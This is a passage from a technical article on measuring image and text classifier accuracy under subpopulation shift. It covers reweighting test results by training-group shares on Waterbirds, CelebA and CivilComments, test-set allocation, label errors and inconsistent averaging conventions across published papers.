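The test share in the weight should be the group's actual share of the test set, even if the intended share was different. Suppose someone draws 5,794 images at random from a distribution with the Waterbirds test proportions and calculates the weights from those proportions. By chance, the sample might contain slightly more waterbirds on water than intended, each with a weight of 1.99, and slightly fewer landbirds on water, each with a weight of 0.099. The weights would then average more than 1, and a perfect classifier could score 101%. In the invented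 example, the standard error of the reweighted average would be 1.2 points, about five times as large as with the actual shares.

Importance sampling can also vary the sampling rate within a group. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) addresses the case where a company must check a deployed classifier but can afford to label only a small sample of its inputs. Within each stratum, the method oversamples inputs that the classifier seems likely to get wrong, such as those with low-confidence predictions. It then weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

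They measure efficiency by comparing the mean squared error with that of simple random sampling, so a value of 2 means the error is half as large. The figures below are for three of their six datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Importance sampling alone | Combined with strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit card defaults | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits (small set) | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |

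On the breast cancer records, importance sampling alone was worse than random sampling because the classifier's scores predicted its mistakes poorly. Adding strata made it better than random sampling. On the digits, however, the combination did worse than importance sampling alone. The largest gain was on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong only 1% of the time. With 100 labels, the combined method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling, which would find only about one mistake on average.

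A benchmark designer could also pick difficult images on purpose, as long as the probability of picking each image is known and included in its weight. But random sampling within each group is safer, because the scores that guide the choice come from one classifier and a benchmark has to work for classifiers that don't exist yet.

### The best test set for the average is not the best for the worst group

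Suppose we can afford n test images and want the average to be as precise as possible. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman gave the solution now known as *Neyman allocation*, which makes the size of each group's sample proportional to its population share times the standard deviation of its scores:

n_g ∝ π_g √(a_g(1 − a_g))

Large groups get more images because they count for more in the average. Groups with accuracy near 50% also get more because their scores vary more.

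A different allocation is best for measuring worst-group accuracy. If we knew which group was worst, we would draw every test image from it, since π_g doesn't affect the precision of a single group's accuracy. Usually we don't know, so a reasonable aim is to minimize the largest standard error of any group. This makes each group's sample size proportional to a_g(1 − a_g), regardless of its share of the population.

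The table compares several ways to divide 5,794 images among the groups in the invented example. The first fixes the number of images in each group to match the training proportions. The last two columns give standard errors in percentage points.

| Allocation | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Error of average | Error for waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
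| Training proportions | 4,227 | 222 | 68 | 1,277 | 0.21 | 6.0 |
| Neyman | 2,968 | 628 | 234 | 1,964 | 0.19 | 3.2 |
| Actual Waterbirds test set | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| Equal groups | about 1,449 | about 1,449 | about 1,449 | about 1,449 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| Smallest maximum group error | 125 | 2,027 | 3,040 | 602 | 0.68 | 0.9 |

Neyman allocation gives waterbirds on land only 234 images. That is more than three times their number at the training proportions, because the classifier does badly on them, but the standard error of the accuracy for this group is still 3.2 points. The last allocation reduces that error to 0.9 points but makes the average more than three times as uncertain as it could be.

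We can also ask where one more image would help most. Morikawa and colleagues show that an additional example from a group reduces the variance of the average by

π_g² a_g(1 − a_g) / [n_g(n_g + 1)]

With the Waterbirds test set and the invented accuracies, adding one waterbird on water would reduce the sampling error of the reweighted average about 70 times as much as adding one waterbird on land. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore not choose a waterbird on land as the next image to add.

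A good compromise is to give every group at least 642 images and divide the rest between the two common groups by Neyman's rule. The test set would then have 2,714 landbirds on land, 1,796 waterbirds on water and 642 images in each of the rare groups. The standard error for waterbirds on land would still be 1.9 points, and the standard error of the average would be 0.19 points, almost as low as possible. Accuracy for landbirds on water would be less precise, with its standard error rising from 0.8 points to 1.6. This test set needs 2,438 waterbirds and only 1,284 were available for Waterbirds, so the compromise is possible only with more data.

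Labeling costs may also differ between groups. If labeling an example from group g costs c_g, Morikawa and colleagues divide the group's Neyman allocation by √c_g. A group that costs four times as much per label would get half as many examples as it otherwise would.

All of these optimal allocations depend on accuracies that are unknown before the test. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro call Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models and use the population proportions instead. Estimating the variances from a small pilot sample and allocating the remaining labels accordingly can fail badly. If a classifier is right 99% of the time on landbirds on land, a pilot of ten images from that group will contain no mistakes about 90% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, and Neyman's formula assigns no more images to a group that has 73% of the weight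 in the average.

Morikawa and colleagues tested a method that avoids this. After each new label, it draws a variance for every stratum from a probability distribution that reflects the remaining uncertainty about that variance. It then takes the next example from the stratum where, given these draws, the expected improvement is largest. A stratum with few labels sometimes gets a high draw, so the method keeps returning to it. On CivilComments, with comments divided into five strata by the model's confidence, the method's mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal numbers from each stratum, and within about 8% of what was possible with known variances. Methods that relied only on the pilot estimates could be more than ten times worse when the pilot was small.

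Even a perfect allocation can bring little benefit. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) compares Neyman with proportional allocation on image datasets, using strata based on predictions of the model's accuracy. On one dataset, the strata had similar variances, so the two allocations were nearly the same. On another, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to a stratum whose variance had been underestimated. On a third, made up of car photographs, Neyman allocation helped a lot, because proportional allocation used most of the labels on images that the model nearly always got right.

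Equal or nearly equal groups are sensible for a public benchmark. They guarantee a standard error of at most 0.5/√n_g for every group with any classifier, and the reweighted average is usually still precise enough. Tuning the group sizes to one model's accuracies would make the test set worse for a later model with different weaknesses.

### Weighting test results and weighting the training loss

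Researchers also apply importance weights to the training loss, which changes the model they get, whereas weighting test results changes only how they summarize a finished model's answers.

A group with a large weight in one set usually has a small weight in the other. Upweighting, the method that Sagawa and colleagues compared with group DRO, gives each group a weight inversely proportional to its share of the training data. In the table, these weights are scaled to average 1 over the training set.

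| Group | Weight on test results | Weight on training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 1.87 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.099 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.105 | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1.99 | 1.13 |

Both columns follow Hsu's rule of dividing the target share by the source share. The test results are reweighted from a balanced test set (the source) to the skewed training distribution (the target). The loss is reweighted from the skewed training set to a distribution with four equal groups.

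A researcher may upweight groups in training and also reweight the test results. The upweighted Waterbirds model had an average accuracy of 95.1%, compared with 97.0% for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues calculated both averages with the same weights on the test results, so the difference comes from a change in the model. Upweighting lowered average accuracy on the training mix by about 2 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points.

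Weighting test results is simple arithmetic with an effect known in advance, whereas the effect of weighting the training loss depends on the model and how it is trained. On MultiNLI, upweighting gave an average accuracy of 81.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, both lower than ERM's 82.8% and 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training put too much emphasis on the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO, which adjusts its weights during training according to each group's loss, raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7%.

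Weights on the loss can also have almost no effect. A large neural network can fit every training example nearly perfectly, so its loss on each is close to zero, and multiplying that loss by 21.4 changes very little. Earlier studies that Sagawa and colleagues cite found that weighting has little effect on such networks unless something, such as a penalty on large parameters, keeps them from fitting the training data perfectly.

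There may be no set of weights that produces the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), but neural networks don't have convex losses. In a small counterexample with two data points, the best compromise has a loss of at most 0.6 on either point. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses instead gives a solution with a loss of 1.0 on one of them, whatever the weights.

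*Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) adds the statistical objection that weights that make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target distribution are usually not the best ones for a limited training set. They make the trained model depend heavily on a few rare examples, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, so a different sample of those examples could lead to a quite different model. Less extreme weights introduce some bias but make the result more stable. Making the evaluation weights less extreme would give the average accuracy for a different mix of groups, so they should be left as they are.

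The weights on test results should also stay at the original training shares when a training method changes the composition of the training data, so that the average still describes performance on the original distribution. Suppose a researcher balances the Waterbirds training set by keeping only 56 images from each group. Each group then makes up 25% of the reduced set, and weighting the invented accuracies by those shares would give an average of 83.5%, instead of the 96.9% given by the original shares.

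*DRoP* (2024), which studies how to discard training examples without harming the worst group, uses the same group weights to compute every average in its main Waterbirds comparison. The average fell rapidly as the method discarded more data. If the weights had come from each reduced training set, each average would have described a different mix of birds and backgrounds, and part of any change could have come from the weights alone.

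## When does the reweighted average equal accuracy under training conditions?

The reweighted average equals accuracy under training conditions if the examples within each group follow the same distribution in the training and test sets, however much the group shares differ. Accuracy under training conditions here means accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training set, since a network may have memorized the training examples.

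### The condition and the size of the error

Let a_g be the classifier's accuracy on new examples of group g from the training source, and b_g its accuracy on group g in the test distribution. Leaving sampling error aside, the reweighted average is Σ_g π_g b_g. If the distributions inside the groups match, then b_g = a_g for every group, and

Σ_g π_g b_g = Σ_g π_g a_g

The right-hand side is accuracy under training conditions. If the distributions don't match, let Δ_g = b_g − a_g be the change in accuracy on group g. Then

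|Σ_g π_g b_g − Σ_g π_g a_g| = |Σ_g π_g Δ_g| ≤ Σ_g π_g |Δ_g|

The error reaches this limit when all the changes go in the same direction. The average is right for every classifier when the distributions match, but it can also be right for a particular classifier by luck, because changes in opposite directions at least partly cancel.

Each Δ_g counts in proportion to the group's training share, so the same change matters far more in a common group than in a rare one:

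| Group | Training share | Effect of a 30-point fall on the reweighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 21.9 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 6.6 points |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 1.2 points |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 0.35 points |

If unusual test images of waterbirds on land lowered accuracy on that group by 30 points, the group's reported accuracy would be 30 points too low, but the reweighted average would hardly change. A one-point fall on landbirds on land would lower the average twice as much. An accurate reweighted average is therefore little evidence that the test set measured the rare group fairly.

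### Changing the examples inside the rare group

Jo and colleagues tested what happens when the rare group contains different kinds of images in training and test. Besides the CelebA version described earlier, in which the blond men wear glasses only in the test set, they built a version of Waterbirds. In that version, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in the training set and all seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, in the test set. The other three groups keep their usual mix of species.

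They compared their method with four others that use group labels: group DRO; LISA, which trains on blends of images; DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data; and PDE, which starts with a balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data. The averages below weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Method on CelebA | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, shifted | Average, ordinary | Average, shifted |
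|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 91.3% |

PDE had the best worst-group accuracy on the ordinary dataset, but that accuracy also fell the most, by 34.7 points. Its average fell by only 0.4 points, so anyone who looked only at the averages would have missed the failure. The error formula predicts a fall of about 0.3 points in the average, because blond men make up 0.85% of the training set.

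The exact sizes of these falls are uncertain because few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, and PDE's three runs on the shifted version varied by ±11.2 points. Some of the fall may come from glasses making hair color harder to judge, even for a model that saw glasses in training.

Jo and colleagues' method assumes that the training examples of a small group may not represent the group well. During training, it shifts the model's internal representation of each image in the direction that most increases the loss, and it allows larger shifts for smaller groups. The maximum shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. This reduced the problem, but the method still lost 18 points on CelebA's worst group.

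On Waterbirds, changing the species seemed to do no harm to some methods. LISA fell from 89.2% to 79.1% and PDE from 90.3% to 84.4%, but group DRO rose from 90.6% to 91.7%. The reason is that Jo and colleagues had also corrected some wrong labels while building the shifted version. To separate the two changes, they ran group DRO and their own method on a version with corrected labels and the usual species:

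| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Original labels, usual species | Corrected labels, usual species | Corrected labels, shifted species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

With the labels held fixed, the new species lowered group DRO's score by 2.4 points and the other method's by 1.4. Correcting the labels had raised their scores by 3.5 and 4.3 points, so for these two methods, a few wrong labels affected the scores more than replacing every species in the rare group. LISA and PDE have no results on the corrected labels with the usual species, so their falls probably understate the harm from the shift.

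### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Jo and colleagues corrected the labels of three landbird species that Waterbirds lists as waterbirds: the western wood pewee, the western meadowlark and the eastern towhee. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) had found the mislabeling earlier, in *MaskTune*, and attributed it to similar species names.

CUB has about 29 test images for each of its 200 species, so the three species should account for about 87 of the 1,284 test waterbirds, or 7%. A classifier that recognized every bird correctly would therefore score about 93% on waterbirds on land. The best methods in Luo and colleagues' comparison also reached about 93%, so some of their answers counted as wrong may be correct. A network can still score higher than 93% if it learns from the training set that meadowlarks count as waterbirds.

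These errors don't violate the condition for reweighting, since they affect the same species in both sets. The reweighted average still estimates how often the classifier would agree with the labels under training conditions. But because some labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would average about 98.4%.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels and also found that some background scenes already had birds in them, so an image labeled "landbird" could show a waterbird too. They removed such images by hand. ERM then scored 80.8% on the worst group, which they compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published.

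The corrections probably explain only a small part of that increase. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues didn't rerun ERM on the original data with their own training settings, and Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM without corrections by tuning it carefully. Group DRO scored 89.3% on the corrected data, below the 91.4% Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original. The gain of about 4 points that Jo and colleagues found is a more believable estimate of how much correcting the labels helps.

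Correcting the labels also changes the groups. About 70 training images show one of the three species, nearly all on water, because the designers put 95% of "waterbirds" there. Correcting the labels while keeping the images raises the number of landbirds on water in the training set from 184 to about 250. This makes the background a less reliable clue, and the weights have to be recalculated from the new counts. Correcting only the test labels would define the groups differently in the two sets, which does violate the condition.

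CUB's species labels also contain errors, at a rate of about 4% according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). Many of these errors probably confuse similar species and wouldn't change a bird's label from landbird to waterbird.

### Wrong group attributes

Errors in the attribute labels can break the condition even if they are equally common in both sets. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) used a vision-language model to tag the backgrounds of CUB photographs as land or water. Suppose such a model mislabeled the backgrounds of 2% of the Waterbirds images.

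In the training set, it would tag about 21 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as being on land. With the 55 it tagged correctly, these would form a group of 76 "waterbirds on land", 28% of them really on water. In the balanced test set, the same error rate would put 13 such images into a group of 642, or 2%. The group would therefore contain a different mix of images in the two sets, only because the test set is balanced.

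With the invented accuracies used earlier (60% for waterbirds on land and 95% for waterbirds on water), the classifier would get about 70% of the tagged group right under training conditions but 61% in the test set. The combined effect across all four groups would make the reweighted average about 0.8 points too low. This error is roughly three times the average's standard error, and a larger test set wouldn't reduce it. Waterbirds itself avoids this problem because its designers chose each background rather than guessing it.

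### Composed and generated images

Waterbirds uses the same cut-and-paste method for its training and test images, so pasting the images together doesn't violate the condition. The condition fails if the training images are real and a designer generates only the test images for the rare groups.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, used image generators to change backgrounds in training images. A designer could make test images with the same tools, but the mismatch could be large. In a pilot with 200 Waterbirds images, an editor that followed written instructions altered the bird in 79% of edits. A vision-language model was supposed to reject bad edits, but the bird was altered in 64% of those it accepted.

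A second editor repainted only the background, so the bird stayed intact. The checking model accepted 88% of these edits, but only 53% of the accepted images actually had the intended background. If a designer used such images as "waterbirds on land", nearly half might still show water. A classifier with the invented accuracies would then score about 76% on the group instead of 60%, which would hide much of the failure. Designers who generate test images should therefore have people check a random sample for both the object and the attribute.

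### Overlapping groups

The formula for the reweighted average requires every example to belong to exactly one group. The 16 groups in CivilComments, one for each pairing of an identity with a label, don't meet this requirement. A comment that mentions Black and LGBTQ people belongs to two groups, and a comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to none. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this departs slightly from the usual framework. The group shares don't add up to one, and dividing by their sum doesn't correct the average.

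Suppose that of 100 comments, 60 mention no identity, 30 mention one and 10 mention two, and that a classifier gets 98%, 90% and 60% of them right, respectively. Its overall accuracy is 91.8%. A weighted average over the identity groups would leave out the 60 comments that mention no identity and count the 10 that mention two twice, giving 78%.

Worst-group accuracy can still be used when groups overlap, because it needs only the accuracy within each group. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still takes the minimum over the 16 overlapping groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) adds a group for each combination of identity pair and label, for a total of 72 groups. This can reveal failures on comments that mention both men and Christians, for example, but it also increases the overlap.

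To compute a reweighted average, researchers need groups that don't overlap and that together cover every comment. Using every combination of the eight identities with each label would give 512 groups, many of them tiny or empty. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) trains on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black people, and evaluates on all 16. The four groups would work for reweighting, since each comment falls into exactly one.

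Dropping comments can also prevent double counting. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which also uses CivilComments, excludes comments that mention more than one identity in the category under study, such as both men and women. This suits its comparison of how often toxic comments mention each identity. For reweighting, dropping these comments only from the test set would change which examples each group contains and violate the condition.

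The simplest solution for CivilComments is to use the raw test average without reweighting. Its designers didn't balance the test set, so this average already roughly reflects the original mix of comments. Koh and colleagues report a raw average of 92.2% for ERM and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%.

### Groups missing from one of the sets

If a group has no test examples, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the reweighted average has a range as wide as the group's share of the training data. For waterbirds on land, that range is only 1.2 points, and a researcher could report it in place of a single average, but the worst-group accuracy would be unknown.

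A group with no training examples has a weight of zero, so its test results don't affect the reweighted average. That weight is correct if the group never occurs under training conditions, and slightly too low if the group is just very rare. When none of 4,795 training images belongs to a group, its share is below about 0.06% with 95% confidence, so leaving it out barely changes the average.

Alavi trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs in images with four added shortcuts, such as a colored border, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. All four would disagree with the label in only about one image in 160,000, and the training set of 8,000 contained no such image. ERM correctly classified 99.2% of new images drawn from the training mix, but 0% of the worst group. The average was accurate, but it didn't show that the classifier had learned nothing useful about cats and dogs.

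### Are the training shares the right reference?

A critic could object that training shares are arbitrary. The 95% figure in Waterbirds is a design choice and doesn't describe any real place. Anyone who uses the classifier will meet a different mix of birds and backgrounds, so accuracy on the training mix may matter little to them.

This is a good reason not to treat the reweighted average as a forecast, but weighting by any other single mix would be just as arbitrary. The training shares at least give every researcher the same reference, and they describe the mix on which ERM minimizes average loss. The practical solution is to publish all the group accuracies, so that readers can calculate the average, Σ_g q_g a_g, for any shares q_g they expect.

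For example, photos from a camera trap in a coastal forest might be 40% landbirds on land, 10% landbirds on water, 30% waterbirds on land and 20% waterbirds on water. With invented accuracies of 99%, 80%, 60% and 95% for these groups, average accuracy would be 84.6%, compared with 96.9% on the training mix.

This calculation also assumes that the birds in each group resemble those in the test set. The assumption matters more here because waterbirds on land have more weight. A 30-point fall in accuracy on that group would lower the camera trap's average by 9 points, compared with 0.35 under the training weights. Users who give the rare group more weight should check more carefully that its test images resemble their own.

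Koh and colleagues make a different argument against relying on the training distribution. Researchers often measure the harm a shift does by comparing accuracy on the training distribution with accuracy on the shifted one, but the shifted data may simply be harder. For instance, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the wheat heads harder to detect even for a model trained on images from those regions. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test data fixed and compare a model trained on the original data with one whose training data included shifted data.

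The gap between an average of 96.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 60% doesn't measure only reliance on the background, since some waterbirds may be hard to recognize on any background. To separate the two causes, a researcher could train a second model with many more waterbirds on land and test both models on the same 642 images. Most datasets lack the extra rare examples this requires. For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues compare average accuracy with worst-group accuracy instead, because many of its groups are small.

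### A direct check

Researchers can check the reweighted average by setting aside a random slice of the training data before training. The slice has the training proportions, so its raw accuracy estimates the same quantity without weights. Koh and colleagues call this a "train-to-train" comparison, and most of the WILDS datasets include held-out examples for it. Related examples, such as comments on the same article, have to be either all in the slice or all in the remaining training data, or the slice's accuracy will be too high.

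A tenth of the Waterbirds training set is about 480 images. At 96.9% accuracy, the standard error for a slice of that size is 0.8 points, and the 95% interval for its difference from the reweighted average is about ±1.6 points. A larger difference would suggest that the common groups differ between the two sets, that the weights are wrong, or that the code has a bug.

The check can't show whether the test set measures the rare group fairly, because the slice would contain only five or six waterbirds on land. Even a 30-point change in their accuracy would move the average by much less than its margin of error.

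For the rare group, it is better to divide the training set into ten slices and train ten models, each without one of the slices. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land then gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The researcher can compare the accuracy on these 56 images with the ten models' average accuracy on the 642 test images of the same group. At an accuracy near 60%, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±13 points, which is wide but narrow enough to detect a 30-point difference that would not be noticeable in the average over all groups.

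## Why are published results hard to compare?

*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) reports two average accuracies for the same ERM models on Waterbirds: 98.1% when each group is weighted by its training share, and 88.1% when all four groups are weighted equally. The worst-group accuracy is 70.7%. Another paper might report either average, or the raw test average, as "average accuracy".

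Wei and colleagues don't report the raw test average, but their other figures nearly determine it. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, only one of the other three group accuracies is free to vary, and none can exceed 100%, so the raw test average must be between 89.6% and 91.0%. It is close to the equal-weight average because both give half the weight to birds on the wrong background.

On CelebA, the raw test average is close to the reweighted one because the official test split has nearly the same group shares as the training set. Wei and colleagues' ERM models average 95.3% when groups are weighted by their training shares and 81.2% when they are weighted equally. The relation between the raw, reweighted and equal-weight averages on one benchmark therefore may not hold on another.

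### Which papers use which average

Papers can use similar names for different metrics. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SubpopBench, which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets. In that paper, "average accuracy" is the raw test average and "adjusted accuracy" is the equal-weight group average. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) introduces the training method SPARE. Its "adjusted average accuracy" weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data.

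| Work | Year | Name of the average | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 2019 | Average accuracy | Reweighted average |
| Koh and colleagues (CivilComments) | 2020 | Average accuracy | Raw test average |
| Wei and colleagues | 2023 | Averaged accuracy | Reweighted and equal-weight, in separate columns |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | 2023 | Average; adjusted | Raw; equal-weight |
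| ViG-Bias | 2024 | Adjusted average accuracy | Reweighted average |
| Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (Waterbirds) | 2024 | Adjusted average accuracy | Reweighted average |
| *DRoP* | 2024 | Average accuracy | Reweighted in the main comparison, raw in an appendix |
| Jo and colleagues | 2025 | Average accuracy | Reweighted average |
| Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT* | 2025 | Train-weighted accuracy | Reweighted average |
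| Marchenko and Somov | 2026 | Mean of all groups | Equal-weight average of balanced accuracies |

The same model can have a much lower average accuracy in one paper than in another just because the papers weight the groups differently. ERM averages 84.1% on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, 14 points below Wei and colleagues' 98.1%. With equal weights, the averages are 83.1% and 88.1%, 5 points apart. If the SubpopBench models made all their landbird mistakes on water backgrounds, their average reweighted to the training distribution would be about 97%.

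Precision also changes with the weights. Only 60.7% of the same SubpopBench models' "waterbird" predictions are correct on the test set. With the training shares and the same assumption about landbirds, about 95% would be correct.

### Does group DRO lower average accuracy?

Sagawa and colleagues' results are often read as showing that group DRO costs 3.5 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds. Whether it appears to have a cost depends on the average:

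| Source | Average | ERM | Group DRO | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Reweighted | 97.0% | 93.5% | −3.5 |
| Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues | Reweighted | 97.3% | 92.0% | −5.3 |
| Wei and colleagues | Reweighted | 98.1% | 93.0% | −5.1 |
| Wei and colleagues | Equal-weight | 88.1% | 91.7% | +3.6 |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Raw | 84.1% | 88.8% | +4.7 |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Equal-weight | 83.1% | 88.5% | +5.4 |

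In the table, group DRO lowers every reweighted average and raises every average that isn't reweighted. Wei and colleagues' two rows come from the same models, so differences in training can't explain why group DRO lowers one average and raises the other. In their comparison of eight methods, ERM has the highest reweighted average and the lowest equal-weight average.

The reweighted average can fall even when worst-group accuracy rises, because the two rare groups together have only 5% of the weight. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, worst-group accuracy rose by 27.7 points. A rise of that size for waterbirds on land would add only 0.3 points to the reweighted average, while a 4-point loss on the two common groups would subtract 3.8.

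The loss in average accuracy is still real. On data with the same group proportions as the training set, the error rate rises from 3.0% to 6.5%, so a user with such data would see more than twice as many mistakes. The loss could be larger or smaller on a different mix of birds and backgrounds.

As a test set's group shares shift linearly from the training shares to equal shares, the average accuracies of ERM and group DRO also change linearly. From Wei and colleagues' figures, we estimate that the two averages are equal when about 31% of the birds are on the wrong background. ERM is more accurate below that point and group DRO above it.

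Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on how the groups are weighted, but it still varies between papers. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, 89.9% in Wei and colleagues' and 78.6% in SubpopBench. The SubpopBench figure is the lowest even though SubpopBench chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, to show the best each method could do. Differences in training and in the search for settings must account for much of the gap.

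### A method that does better on the raw average

*DRoP* plots both averages for the same experiment. Its method trains a preliminary model, then discards training examples at random, keeping a larger fraction of the groups on which that model makes more mistakes. When it keeps 40% or less of the Waterbirds training set, the remaining data are skewed toward the rare groups.

The reweighted average then falls steeply. The researchers argue that training-share weights disadvantage their method, because it deliberately removes examples from the groups with most of the weight. They used these weights in the main comparison to match earlier work, including baseline results copied from another paper. In the appendix they also plot the raw test average, which they call more standard, and on that measure the method compares well with other ways of discarding data.

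A simple example shows how the two plots can differ so much. Suppose a method loses 5 points on landbirds on land, gains 10 on landbirds on water and 20 on waterbirds on land, and leaves waterbirds on water unchanged:

| Average | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Reweighted | −3.0 |
| Raw test average | +4.2 |
| Equal-weight | +6.3 |

The complaint that reweighting puts the method at a disadvantage is fair if the purpose is to judge robustness. But the raw average favors the method, because wrong backgrounds are ten times as common in the test set as in the training set. Readers who want to know how much accuracy would be lost on the original mix by discarding the data need the reweighted plot, in which the method looks worse.

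### The case for each average

The reweighted average shows how much accuracy a method gives up on data like the training data in return for better worst-group accuracy. Rare groups barely affect this average, so papers need to report worst-group accuracy alongside it.

The raw test average is the easiest to compute because it needs no group labels or training counts, and standard evaluation code already returns it. It is also the most natural choice when the test set resembles the intended use. On Waterbirds, however, it reflects a mix of groups that exists only because of how the designers built the test set.

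The equal-weight average doesn't depend on the group proportions in the training or test set, and a classifier can't raise it by favoring the larger class. But it depends on how the designer defines the groups, because splitting one group in two doubles its influence. It also provides less information beyond worst-group accuracy than the reweighted average does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that the equal-weight average and worst-group accuracy rise together almost linearly across the models in SubpopBench. The reweighted average can fall while worst-group accuracy rises, a trade-off many readers want to see.

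Wei and colleagues propose a measure that covers the range between an average and the worst group. Their *δ-worst accuracy* is the lowest accuracy under any mix q within a distance δ of a reference mix r:

δ-worst accuracy = min_q Σ_g q_g a_g, where D(q, r) ≤ δ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. At δ = 0, the result is the average under the reference mix, and for a large enough δ, it is worst-group accuracy. If the reference is four equal groups, one group's share can rise from 25% to about 39% at δ = 0.05, while the others shrink equally.

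| Method on Waterbirds | δ = 0 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.1% | 84.3% | 80.5% | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.7% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 89.9% |

ERM loses 3.8 points after a moderate change in the mix, and group DRO loses 0.5. This comparison is useful to someone who expects the mix to change but doesn't expect every bird to come from the worst group. It still requires choosing a reference mix, and with the training shares as the reference, the ERM row would start at 98.1%.

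### Identifying the average in a published table

Comparison tables often combine new experiments with results copied from earlier papers, so two rows may use different averages. For example, pairing ERM's reweighted 97.0% from Sagawa and colleagues with group DRO's raw 88.8% from SubpopBench would make group DRO look 8.2 points worse than ERM. Pairing SubpopBench's 84.1% for ERM with Sagawa and colleagues' 93.5% for group DRO would make group DRO look 9.4 points better.

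Worst-group accuracy can sometimes reveal which average a row uses. If every group has a weight of at least m and the worst group's accuracy is w, then even perfect accuracy on the other groups gives

average ≤ 1 − m(1 − w)

On the Waterbirds test set, m is 11.1% for the raw average and 25% for the equal-weight one.

In the Waterbirds results that Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues list for SPARE and its competitors, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%, so its raw average could be at most 95.9% and its equal-weight average at most 90.7%. The reported average is 97.3%, so it must be a reweighted average, as the paper says. George, a method that infers the groups by clustering, has a worst-group accuracy of 76.2% and a reported average of 95.7%. These figures rule out an equal-weight average but not a raw one.

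The table also includes LfF, a method that trains a deliberately biased network to help correct a second one. Its average accuracy is 91.2% and its worst-group accuracy is 78.0%. These numbers are consistent with any of the three conventions, and the table gives no spread between runs for them, which suggests that they came from another paper. The arithmetic can't rule out that the table's rows mix conventions, though nothing in the table shows that they do.

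The check works best for models with very low worst-group accuracy. For robust models the three averages are closer together, so a mistake about the convention also matters less. Wei and colleagues' two averages differ by 10 points for ERM and by 1.4 points for group DRO.

### UrbanCars: measuring gaps from a reweighted average

UrbanCars, a benchmark that combines cars with backgrounds and second objects, uses the reweighted average as a baseline and calls it "in-distribution accuracy". It weights accuracy on each of the eight groups by that group's share of the training set.

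Researchers then subtract this baseline from the accuracy on images with conflicting cues. The result is usually negative, and they call it a gap. Bai and colleagues give the figures needed to calculate the gaps for an ERM classifier trained on features from a CLIP model:

| Test images | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix (reweighted) | 97.1% | – |
| Only the background conflicts | 69.4% | −27.7 |
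| Only the object conflicts | 81.5% | −15.6 |
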